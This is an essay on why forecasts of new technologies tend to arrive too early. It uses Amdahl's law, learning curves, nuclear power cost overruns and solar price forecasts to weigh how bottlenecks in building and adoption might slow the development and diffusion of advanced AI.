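# Logistical bottlenecks and late technologies: the historical record and what it implies for advanced AI

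## The claim and how one slow step limits a whole technology

A technology can work for years before many people are able to use it. After the first successful demonstration, people still have to find suppliers, train crews, obtain permits, stock spare parts, and change the firms and rules that surround the new machine. Part of this work is logistics, which means getting materials, equipment, workers, permits and maintenance to the right place in time. The money and time needed to fit a working technology into existing equipment, organisations and rules are its integration cost. Both now matter to arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because several AI companies and many researchers expect very large changes within a few years.

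The claim is that forecasters expect new technologies too early, even when they understand the technology well. According to this argument, they extrapolate from a technology's capability, meaning what it can do in a test or demonstration, and leave out the slower work of building, supplying, maintaining and integrating it.

Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, made an early statement of the claim in *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (1953). He contrasted "academic" reactors, which are small, cheap, simple and still on paper, with "practical" ones, which are under construction, late, expensive and held up by apparently trivial problems such as corrosion. A typical paper design assumed fuel that would yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of heat per ton in water at 600 °F. No fuel element of that type had passed 4,000, and eight years of work had not produced a really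 satisfactory casing for the fuel even at 200 °F. Rickover thought the optimists dominated because designers of paper reactors have the time and inclination to talk, while people who build real ones "speak less and worry more". A note on the web edition of the memo adds that reactors have since exceeded 60,000 megawatt-days per ton, so the obstacle he described was eventually overcome.

Sixty-five years later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks turned the same idea into a rule of thumb in IEEE Spectrum's *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success*. A technology that nobody has shown in the laboratory is a long way off, one that exists only as prototypes is still distant, and one that already runs at scale and needs only gradual refinement may come fairly soon. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse*, Vaclav Smil complains that people base their expectations of progress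 on microchips, where the number of components came to double about every 18 months. By contrast, US corn yields have risen by 2% a year since 1950, a rate at which doubling takes 35 years, and the energy needed to make a tonne of steel fell by about 1.7% a year between 1950 and 2010.

These judgements come from experienced people who chose their own examples, so they cannot show how often forecasters make this error. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, Andrew Odlyzko accepts that forecasts are generally too optimistic but lists railways, cars, computers and wireless telephony as technologies that exceeded expectations, sometimes those of their own inventors. Only collections of forecasts scored against outcomes can show whether optimism or pessimism is the more common error.

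### Four ways to miss a date

A forecast with a date can fail because the science does not work. Fusion power is close to an example of this. The reaction works in the sun and in hydrogen bombs, but Brooks wrote in 2018 that, after some 50 years of work, nobody was confident of being close to solving all the engineering problems.

A technology can also fail because it works but nobody can build it cheaply or quickly. Brooks's example is the Hyperloop, a proposal to send passenger capsules at close to the speed of sound through tubes with most of the air pumped out. No single requirement looks impossible, but there are many, including an airtight tube hundreds of kilometres long, life support in each capsule, stations that seal, a way to reach passengers stranded far from a station, land rights and insurance.

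A technology can also be delayed after it is built, because users must reorganise before they gain anything from it. Engineers had fully defined IPv6, the successor to the internet's address system, by 1996. In 2010 the target date for the switchover was 2012. At the end of 2017, IPv6 still accounted for under 2% of the traffic through Amsterdam's internet exchange, and its share among users of Google's services was just over 20%. The protocol lacked nothing essential, but the owners of networks and devices had to switch to it, and the old system still worked for most of them.

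Finally, people may never want the product, even if it exists at a tolerable price. Odlyzko considers this human factor the main difficulty in predicting technology.

Only failures to build cheaply or quickly, and failures of users to reorganise, support the claim about logistics and integration. A device that breaks a law of physics would have failed however good its supply chain. In practice, these kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. Fusion's advocates can reasonably call theirs a building problem, and weak demand at one price may only mean that nobody has yet found a way to make the product for less.

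### Two claims about AI

Applied to AI, the claim can mean either that practical frictions slow the improvement of AI systems or that they slow the systems' effects on the world, whatever the systems can do in tests. The essay "AI as Normal Technology" is the best-known argument for the second version.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) separate the obstacles to AI rapidly improving AI from the obstacles to AI speeding up technology more broadly. The first set includes diminishing returns to research, limits on data and on compute (the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems), tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They think AI-driven research could overcome all of these, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed. They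 also allow that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and compliance with regulation all take time.

Evidence for one version need not support the other. If a hospital takes eight years to adopt a diagnostic program, that is not evidence of how fast the program's developer can train the next one. A shortage of training chips would delay the next model, but firms could still adopt the last one. A few constraints affect both development and adoption. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names chip fabrication and electricity grid expansion as possible limits on both, though it thinks a stall is unlikely.

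Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the same separation in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He describes one fast exponential for the capability of models and a second, downstream of it, for diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions. Patel suggested that "diffusion is cope", meaning that a model's defenders blame slow customers when it cannot do the work. He argued that firms hire people all the time, even though a person is harder to recruit and train than a copy of a vetted model is to install. Amodei replied that large enterprises must take even an easy product through legal review, security and compliance, so they adopt it months after start-ups do, though still faster than they usually take up new technology. Amodei sells the product, so he has a reason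 to prefer this explanation, but Patel's objection overlooks the routines firms already have for taking on people. Adoption figures alone cannot settle the matter, because use can be low either when a tool falls short of its demonstration or when a firm is slow to reorganise.

AI could cause harm quickly even if its benefits come slowly. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that when output depends on every link in a chain, the gains come only once nearly all the links are strong, but a bad actor needs to break only one.

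### Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the step or input that sets the pace of a whole process, so that speeding up the others gains little. The standard way to work out how little comes from computer design:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If a job takes 100 days and 80 of them are made ten times faster, those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same. The job then takes 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. Making the same 80 days a hundred times faster gives a speed-up of 4.8, and even eliminating them would give only 5, because the 20 slow days would remain. Halving the slow part after the original tenfold improvement helps more than eliminating the fast part, since the job then takes 18 days, a speed-up of 5.6.

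The rule is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer who was arguing against computers built from many processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that data housekeeping had taken up about 40% of executed instructions for a decade, and that this work seemed sequential, so extra processors could not share it. He thought specialised machines might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third, which would limit them to five to seven times the speed of a single processor. His paper has no equations, and other people wrote the formula later.

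The law now appears regularly in writing about AI. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design: if writing a candidate design takes 20% of a project and AI makes that step 20 times faster, the whole project goes 1.235 times faster. The paper assumes the 20% for illustration, and acknowledges that real workflows are not serial and that AI may also speed up specification, debugging and checking. At Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, human review of that code has become a new bottleneck.

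The formula assumes that the slow share is fixed and unavoidable. Both assumptions can fail, because someone may speed up the slow step, find a way round it, or change the job. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) shows how much changing the job can matter. It reports on three physics programs at Sandia National Laboratories with sequential shares of 0.4% to 0.8%. On 1,024 processors, the formula allows speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's group measured 1,016 to 1,021. The group had given the larger machine a larger problem instead of running the old one faster, and the sequential part had hardly grown with the problem.

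So the right calculation depends on the question. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Gustafson's point to work with AI agents: more agents let people finish more routine problems in the same time, but they do not shorten a novel problem that waits on human thought. Similarly, a laboratory may screen more compounds, as forecast, without a particular drug reaching patients by the forecast year. Amdahl himself treated bottlenecks as less fixed than they are in the law named after him. He wrote that it is hard to foresee how engineers will overcome the current bottleneck, since they would already have removed an easy one, but that they had overcome one after another.

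Economists have a more general version, which turns on whether inputs are complements or substitutes. Inputs are complements if more of one cannot make good a shortage of another, and substitutes if it can. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output Y in terms of the output Yᵢ of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and even if the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would only equal the output of the remaining task. At σ = 1/2 the expression reduces to 1/Y = Σ 1/Yᵢ, which is Amdahl's law again, with the times of the separate tasks adding up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research, where the risk of a bottleneck in human labour, compute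 or data depends on how complementary those inputs are.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on how long the slow tasks remain weak links. If automation continues as it has across US private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only once machines take over the last of the slow tasks. These dates deserve little weight, because the paper is a preliminary draft and its record of which tasks firms automated comes from queries to ChatGPT, a step the two economists call heroic.

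Forecasters have mistaken complements for substitutes before. Both supporters and opponents of the early railways expected them to replace horses. But trains carried much more freight, which horses had to haul to the station, and Odlyzko notes that the number of horses in Britain did not peak until 1905.

### Critical paths and learning curves

Amdahl's law adds up the times of steps that follow one another, but in most projects some steps run side by side, and those together take only as long as the longest of them. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and it sets the earliest finishing date, as the US Government Accountability Office explains in *Ten Best Practices*, its guidance on schedules. If a building takes 18 months and the machine that goes into it has a lead time (the wait between order and delivery) of 30 months, putting up the building faster won't make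 it open any sooner.

None of this arithmetic shows whether a slow or expensive step will stay that way. For costs, the usual tool is the learning curve:

unit cost = C₁ · x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and b measures how steeply costs fall. The learning rate, the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative production doubles, is 1 − 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) traces the relationship to Wright's work on aeroplane production in 1936. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase in cumulative production, cut unit cost to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of its starting level. If costs rise with experience, b and the learning rate are negative.

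Costs on an experience curve fall with cumulative output, not with time. A factory that makes the same number of units every year needs one year to double its first year's total, then two more years, then four, and the tenth doubling takes 512 years. *Model-based and empirical analyses of stochastic fluctuations in economy and finance* (2024) makes the general point that cost declines fade away when production does not grow. The difference is easy to overlook because cumulative output usually grows at a fairly smooth exponential rate. When it does, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on output and forecasts based on time are much the same. They diverge when orders stop, and a forecast based on time alone will miss the slowdown in cost declines.

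A learning rate for something nobody has yet made in quantity is an assumption. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the formula in cost estimates for fusion plants and sensibly treats it as a source of uncertainty as well as savings.

Amdahl's law also applies when learning lowers the cost of only part of a product. Suppose a component makes up 80% of the cost and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production, while installation makes up the other 20% and never gets cheaper. After ten doublings, the whole product costs about 29% of what it did at the start, rather than the 11% it would cost if installation had also become cheaper at the same rate. Installation's share of the total cost has risen from 20% to 70%.

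## Nuclear power: reactors that became dearer as more were built

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms to boil water, and the steam turns a turbine, as in a coal plant. In *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article for the Bulletin of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Goodman and Krymm reported that there were two small power reactors in 1955. They expected about 200 in 19 countries by the end of 1975, with a combined capacity of some 92 gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is roughly the output of a single large reactor. Forecasters in the early 1970s could therefore draw on utilities' experience of ordering, building and running reactors, not just on laboratory demonstrations. Even so, their main forecast for 2000 was about ten times too high.

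### Forecasts and outcomes

Goodman and Krymm collected forecasts of what US nuclear capacity would be in 1980. The forecast made in 1962 was 40 GW. It rose to 75 GW in 1964, 95 in 1966, 145 in 1967 and a peak of 151 in 1971, then fell to 132 in 1972 and 102 in 1974. In *Growth projections and development trends for nuclear power*, Semenov, Dastidar and colleagues put US capacity at 95 GW at the end of 1988, so the country reached the 1966 forecast about eight years late. CSIS's *China's Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan* puts US capacity at 102.5 GW in 2025, about what forecasters in 1974 had expected for 1980.

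The forecasts for 2000 were further off. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast 850 to 1,400 GW. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes another forecast of 1,200 GW to the Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics office. It included almost 700 GW of new capacity between 1990 and 2000, when US capacity shrank slightly.

| Capacity in 2000 | Forecast made in | Expected (GW) | Actual (GW) |
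|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1974 | 850–1,400 | 98 |
| World, most likely case | 1974 | 3,600 | 351 |
| World, maximum case | 1974 | 5,300 | 351 |
| World | 1980 | 1,030–1,650 | 351 |

The IAEA counted 438 nuclear plants in operation worldwide at the end of 2000, with a total capacity of 351 GW. By 1980 it had cut its forecast for 2000 by more than half, but even the low end of the new range was almost three times the actual capacity.

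Critics of nuclear power often quote a different IAEA forecast from 1974, of 4,450 GW, which edie's *Nuclear power no longer competitive* rounds to 4,500. Goodman and Krymm trace the agency's estimates of that year to a paper by J. A. Lane and colleagues for the World Energy Conference in Detroit. The revised version of that paper gives a most likely figure of 3,600 GW and a maximum of 5,300, and 4,450 is halfway between them. Someone may have averaged the two, or the number may come from the paper before its revision. The 3,600 GW figure makes the fairer comparison, because the maximum was a hypothetical case for testing whether uranium supplies could meet demand, and it assumed that every constraint peculiar to nuclear power would disappear within ten years.

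Goodman and Krymm acknowledged construction problems, bottlenecks in critical materials and components, and difficulties with finance, regulation and public acceptance. They warned that nobody could yet quantify several of these, but still concluded that "regardless of temporary delays and possible setbacks", nuclear stations would probably generate more than half of the world's electricity by 2000. The actual share in 2000 was about 16%.

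Their confidence came from the price of fuel. They calculated that, after the oil shock of 1973–74, a nuclear plant would save $70 a year per kilowatt of capacity compared with an oil-fired one. The forecast also depended on nuclear plants not costing much more to build. Three or four years of savings would cover the largest difference they expected in building costs, which implies a difference of at most about $280 per kilowatt.

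### Later plants cost more than the first ones

Engineers who estimate the cost of reactors usually assume that later copies of a design will be cheaper. Engineers who follow one international guideline assume that costs fall 6% with each doubling of capacity, once 8 GW of a design has been built. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, compared such assumptions with the record of 107 US plants. They used the inflation-adjusted overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. The learning rate was −115%, meaning that each doubling of the total capacity built in the United States multiplied the cost per unit of capacity by about 2.15.

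An industry average could conceal savings on individual designs if utilities kept moving to larger and more complicated reactors. The researchers therefore examined the four standard designs that had passed the 8 GW mark separately. Costs rose with experience in all four. The first plant was the cheapest of its type in three cases and among the cheapest in the fourth. Plants of the same design were not identical, however, and differences between sites may explain part of the rise. Eash-Gates and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Berthélemy and Rangel, which found that standardisation did lower costs in the United States and France.

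Eash-Gates and colleagues used a government database that divides the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts, and calculated each account's share of the total increase between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, which cover support for the work rather than the physical plant, made up 72% of the rise. The largest increases among them were in head-office engineering, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The reactor design stayed the same throughout this period. The database's compilers blamed the spread of safety rules and codes, designs that kept changing in response, too little time between engineering and construction, rework, and low morale among workers.

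The team then modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost per watt is a sum over materials:

cost = Σ (Vᵢ/Q) · (fᵢpᵢ + wᵢ/vᵢ)

V is the volume of the structure, Q the plant's electrical output, f the fraction of the volume that a material takes up, p the material's price, w the hourly wage and v the volume a worker installs per hour. Halving v doubles the labour cost per cubic metre, even if the design and wages stay the same. Between 1976 and 1987, v fell by about 50% for concrete and 40% for steel.

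After 1987, the design itself became the main source of extra cost. To improve safety with less equipment and less action by operators, Westinghouse's newer AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow to cool the containment building in an emergency. This required separating the steel shell from the concrete around it, and both needed more material because each had to stand on its own. The steel was five times thicker in 2017 than in 1987, which alone accounted for 70% of the building's cost increase over those thirty years. From 1976 to 2017, the building's cost more than doubled.

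Direct spending on the containment was only 3–4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so this result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it for the whole plant. But civil works as a whole make up 30–50% of the cost, and workers build much of the rest on site in a similar way.

The paper reports that crews at the two most recent US projects, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, installed steel three to four times more slowly than industry guidelines assume, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly. A general decline in building productivity cannot explain this, because productivity fell about 14% in US construction as a whole and five to six times faster in nuclear construction. Prefabricated wall modules were supposed to help at both sites, but after lifting a module into place, crews still had to weld it, run pipes and cables through it and pass it through quality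 control. The average rate for installing steel was no better than in earlier years.

In the researchers' scenarios, either automated construction or high-strength materials would cut the direct cost of the containment by a little over a third from its 2017 level, which would still leave it above the 1976 cost.

### How a changed drawing becomes a larger debt

If a designer knows in advance that a pipe has to pass through a steel beam, the beam arrives with a hole in it. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) describes what can happen when the change comes after the beam is in place. Workers may have to cut the hole on site or reinforce the beam, or engineers may have to redesign the whole piping system while other crews stop. At a nuclear plant the change also needs paperwork. At Diablo Canyon in California, staff had to document even a simple clash between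 two components, refer it to an engineer, draw the solution and get it approved, which took days or weeks. Meanwhile the crew moved to another job, and later moved back. There were thousands of such changes, and a large site can employ 5,000 workers.

A 1980 survey of craft workers found that they lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowded work areas and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work. Inspectors added to the delay because they interpreted the same specification differently and sometimes made crews remove and reinstall work.

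A single error can also add costs under several contracts. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) traces the costs of an error in a component drawing. The factory finds it and sends the drawing back. The owner then pays the designers to correct it, the factory for its idle time, the site crews for waiting, and the lenders for the extra months.

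Interest grows with construction time even if the overnight cost stays the same. If a utility borrows the full $5 billion cost of a plant at 8% and spends it in equal instalments at the start of each year, it owes about $6.3 billion after five years. If the same spending is spread over ten years, it owes about $7.8 billion, and the interest has more than doubled. If the delay also doubles the overnight cost, the debt reaches about $15.6 billion, roughly two and a half times that of the five-year plant. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of US plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. The −115% learning rate excludes this interest.

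Delay can also cause further delay. A plant that takes ten years to build will face more new safety rules than one that takes five, and each rule may require changes to finished work. IFP puts the shortest US construction time at four years in the late 1960s and eight in the mid-1970s.

Forsyth and colleagues estimate how much each mechanism contributes by comparing two model plants of the same size, both entering service in 1987. The well-run plant takes 72 months and costs $1.46 billion before interest, and the typical one takes 98 months and costs $2.53 billion. Of the total cost gap, including interest, they attribute 47.7% to rework, 30.1% to low productivity, 18.2% to financing and 4.0% to supply delays. These shares depend on the model's inputs. For example, the assumed interest rate of 4% is far below what utilities paid in the 1980s, and a higher rate would increase financing's share.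 The small share for supply delays also understates the role of logistics, since some of the low productivity came from crews without materials or tools.

### How much of the shortfall construction can explain

Electricity use also grew much more slowly than forecasters had assumed. Semenov and colleagues report growth of about 7% a year in industrial countries before the oil crisis of the early 1970s, and 3% a year over the following 15 years. Over 25 years, demand would grow 5.4-fold at 7% a year but only 2.1-fold at 3%.

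If demand had slowed in this way worldwide until 2000, and nuclear power had kept its expected share, the forecast of 3,600 GW would have fallen to about 1,390 GW even with no construction problems. The actual total was a quarter of that. Slower demand therefore explains roughly a factor of 2.6 in the tenfold shortfall, and everything else a factor of about 4. The same calculation for the United States reduces the forecast from 1,200 GW to about 460 GW, still almost five times the actual 98 GW. This estimate probably overstates the effect of demand, because electricity use in developing countries kept growing at almost 7% a year.

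Construction costs explain only part of the remaining factor, along with public opposition, competition from other fuels, and political decisions to stop ordering reactors. These causes are also hard to separate. When demand slowed, utilities cancelled or postponed planned plants, and postponing a plant partway through construction adds interest, so weak demand caused some of the high costs. High costs also led to cancellations. IFP describes several plants in Washington State that the utility cancelled in the 1980s after their estimated cost rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion.

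The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which a reactor core partly melted, worsened the decline but did not start it. Forecasts of US capacity had already fallen by about 30% between 1970 and 1974. According to IFP, US plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 per kilowatt or less in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much.

People disagree most about regulation. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus criticises supporters of nuclear power who deny that regulation significantly affected costs. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction practice grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and many of the new requirements applied to plants already under construction. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost to safety staff and procedures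 interfering with work on site. IFP cites the 30% as a share of the cost increase for whole plants, but the study's figure covers only the containment building.

Regulation and construction problems partly overlap as explanations for the rising cost, because much of the cost of regulation comes from rework, inspection and waiting. Some of the rules also corrected real omissions, and early plants were cheap partly because their designs were incomplete. For example, designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

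### South Korea and China

South Korea is the best-known evidence that rising costs are not built into the technology. In the international data that Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus published in 2016, and that IFP reproduces, it is the only country where construction costs seem to have fallen steadily. The figures come from the Korean utility without an independent audit, and some experts doubt them. Eash-Gates and colleagues make the same complaint about cost data from China and Japan. Construction times are harder to dispute than costs, however, and all three countries have built reactors faster than the global median since 1990. Since cost and construction time tend to rise and fall together, South Korea's costs may well have fallen, though by an uncertain amount.

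*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) collects construction costs from public sources. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, overnight costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. Chinese builders typically finish a reactor in five to six years, about half the time French or American builders take.

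Liu and colleagues think the main reason is that China gradually replaced imported parts with its own. It bought foreign reactors in the 1990s while Chinese firms took over the civil engineering and the simpler components. From 2005 they moved on to reactor cores and other safety-critical parts, and built about 30 reactors of two domestic types. Some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones. A central regulator kept the rules stable, and steady orders kept the workforce together. Cheap state loans also reduced the total bill, but not overnight costs, which exclude interest.

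The Chinese record therefore differs from that of factory-made solar panels, whose cost fell continuously. Replacing imports lowers costs only once, which is consistent with the levelling-off since then. Liu and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between countries, because exchange rates and inflation differ. However, the website MIT Climate puts construction in China, South Korea, India and Russia well below $3,000 per kilowatt, and errors in exchange rates are unlikely to account for the whole difference from American costs. In *Why nuclear power plant are so expensive, especially in the West*, Toke discusses the Chinese study but still expects costs to keep rising. He cites the Baumol effect, the tendency of labour-intensive work to become relatively more expensive as productivity and wages rise elsewhere. This may apply to construction in the West, but it does not explain two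 decades of stable costs in China, where wages also rose.

Older American studies suggest that experience did reduce costs when it stayed with the same people. Forsyth and colleagues cite Komanoff's finding that costs fell by 7% each time an engineering firm doubled the number of plants it had built. In another study they cite, overnight costs were 35% lower where the owner managed construction itself. These savings were small beside the general rise in costs, but they suggest that a country's total number of reactors is a poor measure of what any one team has learned.

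### Vogtle and the reactors now planned

The two newest reactors in the United States, Vogtle 3 and 4, connected to the grid in 2023 and 2024. The first estimate for the pair was $14 billion. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, Pielke puts the final cost at about $35 billion for 2,200 megawatts, or $15,700 per kilowatt. By IFP's estimate, financing accounts for almost half of that cost. Wrongly placed reinforcing bars delayed the project by six months. A rule on aircraft impact, issued seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP1000 design, forced the builders to change the containment building during construction. In 2020–21, work planned to take one hour took 1.3 to 1.4 hours. The owners of VC Summer abandoned two reactors of the same design in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

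Energy Analytics' *Financing the nuclear future* attributes much of Vogtle's extra cost to problems that would not recur, and a second pair of reactors could well be cheaper. But utilities had not started building another conventional reactor by the time Vogtle was complete, so its crews and suppliers had no next plant where they could apply what they had learned.

Governments have nevertheless set large new targets, and technology companies now want nuclear power for their data centres. The United States aims to quadruple its capacity by 2050, which would take about 300 GW of new plants, or more than 12 GW a year until then. China, which has the world's largest programme, approves about ten reactors a year and plans to have 110 GW by 2030. The US government announced an $80 billion deal for new plants in October 2025, according to a headline that MIT Climate (2026) cites. At Vogtle's price,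 that would buy about 5 GW. Nuclear News' *IAEA again raises global nuclear power projections* (2025) reports that the agency's high case for world capacity in 2050 is 2.6 times the 2024 level of 377 GW, or about 980 GW. That is less than the lowest forecast for 2000 that the IAEA made in 1980.

Small reactors are meant to move work from the site to a factory, where learning may be easier. They have missed earlier target dates. In 1989, Semenov and colleagues described an American programme for reactors of 600 megawatts or less that manufacturers might offer in the 1990s. Canada's first small-reactor project, in Ontario, was about to start construction in May 2025, at a cost of C$20.9 billion. In the United States, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's cost projections, *Nuclear* (2024), begin in 2030 for advanced reactors, based mainly on the timetable of the government's demonstration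 programme. Estimates of the learning rate for small reactors go up to about 10%, but they rest on expected savings from factory production, and nobody can measure the actual rate until buyers have ordered many copies.

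## Solar power: early forecasts too high, later forecasts too low

Photovoltaic cells turn sunlight directly into electricity, and factories assemble them into flat panels called modules. Unlike small reactors so far, modules have had a long run of orders for nearly identical copies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of one watt of module capacity at $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it was $0.82. In the 1970s, advocates of solar power hoped for far more renewable energy by 2000 than arrived, but from the 2000s official projections of solar capacity were far too low.

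### The hopes of the 1970s

In *Energy Strategy*, the physicist Amory Lovins (1976) proposed that the United States move to efficient energy use and small-scale renewable sources. He described as "plausible and realistic" a growth pattern in which these sources, with aggressive support, would overtake even the most optimistic federal estimates of nuclear electricity output during the 1990s. Official projections when he wrote ran to 450–800 reactors by 2000. Under the same growth pattern, the sources would meet virtually all of the country's energy needs by 2025.

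Three years later, President Jimmy Carter's *Solar Energy Message to the Congress* (1979) set a national goal of getting 20% of energy from solar and other renewable sources, including wood, other plant matter and hydropower, by 2000. According to Good Morning America, the share was only about 8% in 2020. Lovins gives 10% for 2015, probably because he counts differently. By either count, the share was at most half the goal 15 years or more after the deadline.

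Carter's 20% was a goal, and Lovins says in *A trip down the soft energy path*, a look back after forty years, that his article was "explicitly not a forecast". He says renewables finally took off around 2010, roughly 35 years late, and blames federal policy, which he considers largely hostile for 32 of those 40 years. Federal support did weaken early. By June 1981, after Ronald Reagan had replaced Carter, government auditors at the GAO were urging the energy department to set a new solar goal (*DOE Needs To Reestablish a Solar Energy Goal*, 1981).

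Besides policy, the high price of photovoltaic modules was an obstacle. Farmer and Lafond report that it fell by about 10% a year after 1980. Working back from 2013 at that rate gives roughly $25 a watt in 1980, about thirty times the 2013 price. Lovins expected most of the growth to come from solar heating, wind and fuels made from plant waste. He called cheap photovoltaics "exotic" and inessential, but photovoltaics eventually grew fastest.

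Lovins was much more accurate about demand. By his account, a later review found that his forecast of total US energy use in 2000 was within 4% of actual use, while the best econometric forecasts of the time were 60–70% too high.

### The International Energy Agency's outlooks

In 2010, projections in the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook* implied about 85 GW of solar capacity worldwide by 2017. The actual figure was about 400 GW, according to the German broadcaster DW. The world added almost 99 GW in 2017 alone, more than the total capacity the IEA had projected for that year.

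The IEA's main scenario in 2018 was again too low. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reports that the scenario showed annual additions falling to 90 GW by 2035, less than the total for 2017. Within about three years, the industry was installing some 135 GW a year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the error recurred, with each new edition starting from the latest, higher level of annual installations and assuming that they would stay at about that level.

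The IEA's defence, as a critic sums it up in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020), is that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main scenario projects what would happen if governments did what they had said they would do. This is a reasonable defence of a single miss, because a modeller who assumes that a subsidy will end has not made a mistake if the government then extends it.

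That defence is weaker when the errors go the same way for so long. The IEA says its model is designed to replicate how energy markets function. A peer-reviewed check of all the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarises, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar were much too low. Commercial analysts, who do make forecasts, also underestimated solar. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that annual installations would level off at 120–125 GW through 2024. Installations comfortably exceeded that range within about two years.

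Policy assumptions do not explain the cost errors either. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar system costs for 2010–2020 from nine teams that model the economy and climate together. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%, even in scenarios with very strong climate policy. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which adds up to 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

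Way and colleagues trace part of the error to limits that the modellers added themselves. In these models, wider use makes a technology cheaper, which leads to still wider use. Without limits, the modelled construction of solar plants would be faster than anyone could achieve in practice. Modellers therefore capped the rate of construction and set floor costs, below which the price could never fall. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. The forecasters had allowed for practical obstacles, as critics of technological optimism recommend, but had greatly overestimated them.

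### Why modules kept getting cheaper

A module factory makes the same product thousands of times a day. If engineers find a way to use less silicon or break fewer cells, they can test it within weeks and apply it to everything the factory makes afterwards. A reactor builder may wait a decade to apply a lesson, and then with a different crew. Most of the skilled work on a module is also finished before it reaches the site. Modules suit many kinds of buyer, from satellite builders to householders and power companies, so the industry did not depend on very large orders from a few utilities.

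Lovins had made the general argument in 1976, using car engines as his example. He estimated that a factory could make diesel generators for less than $40 per kilowatt, while the equivalent machinery in central power stations cost perhaps ten times as much, partly because nobody mass-produced it.

Later research links how fast a product's cost falls to how complex it is and how much it must be customized for each buyer. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts to rate those two features rather than estimate future costs, then used the record of other technologies to convert the ratings into learning rates. When they tested the method on solar modules, wind turbines and solar-thermal plants, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

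The learning curve gives a rough idea of how fast module makers learned. Way and colleagues report that the energy supplied by photovoltaics grew by 44% a year for thirty years. If cumulative production grew at the same rate, and prices fell by 10% a year, then

b = ln(1/0.90) / ln(1.44) ≈ 0.29

and the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is about 18%. The periods behind the two figures do not match exactly, and prices can move away from costs for years at a time, so this is only an approximation.

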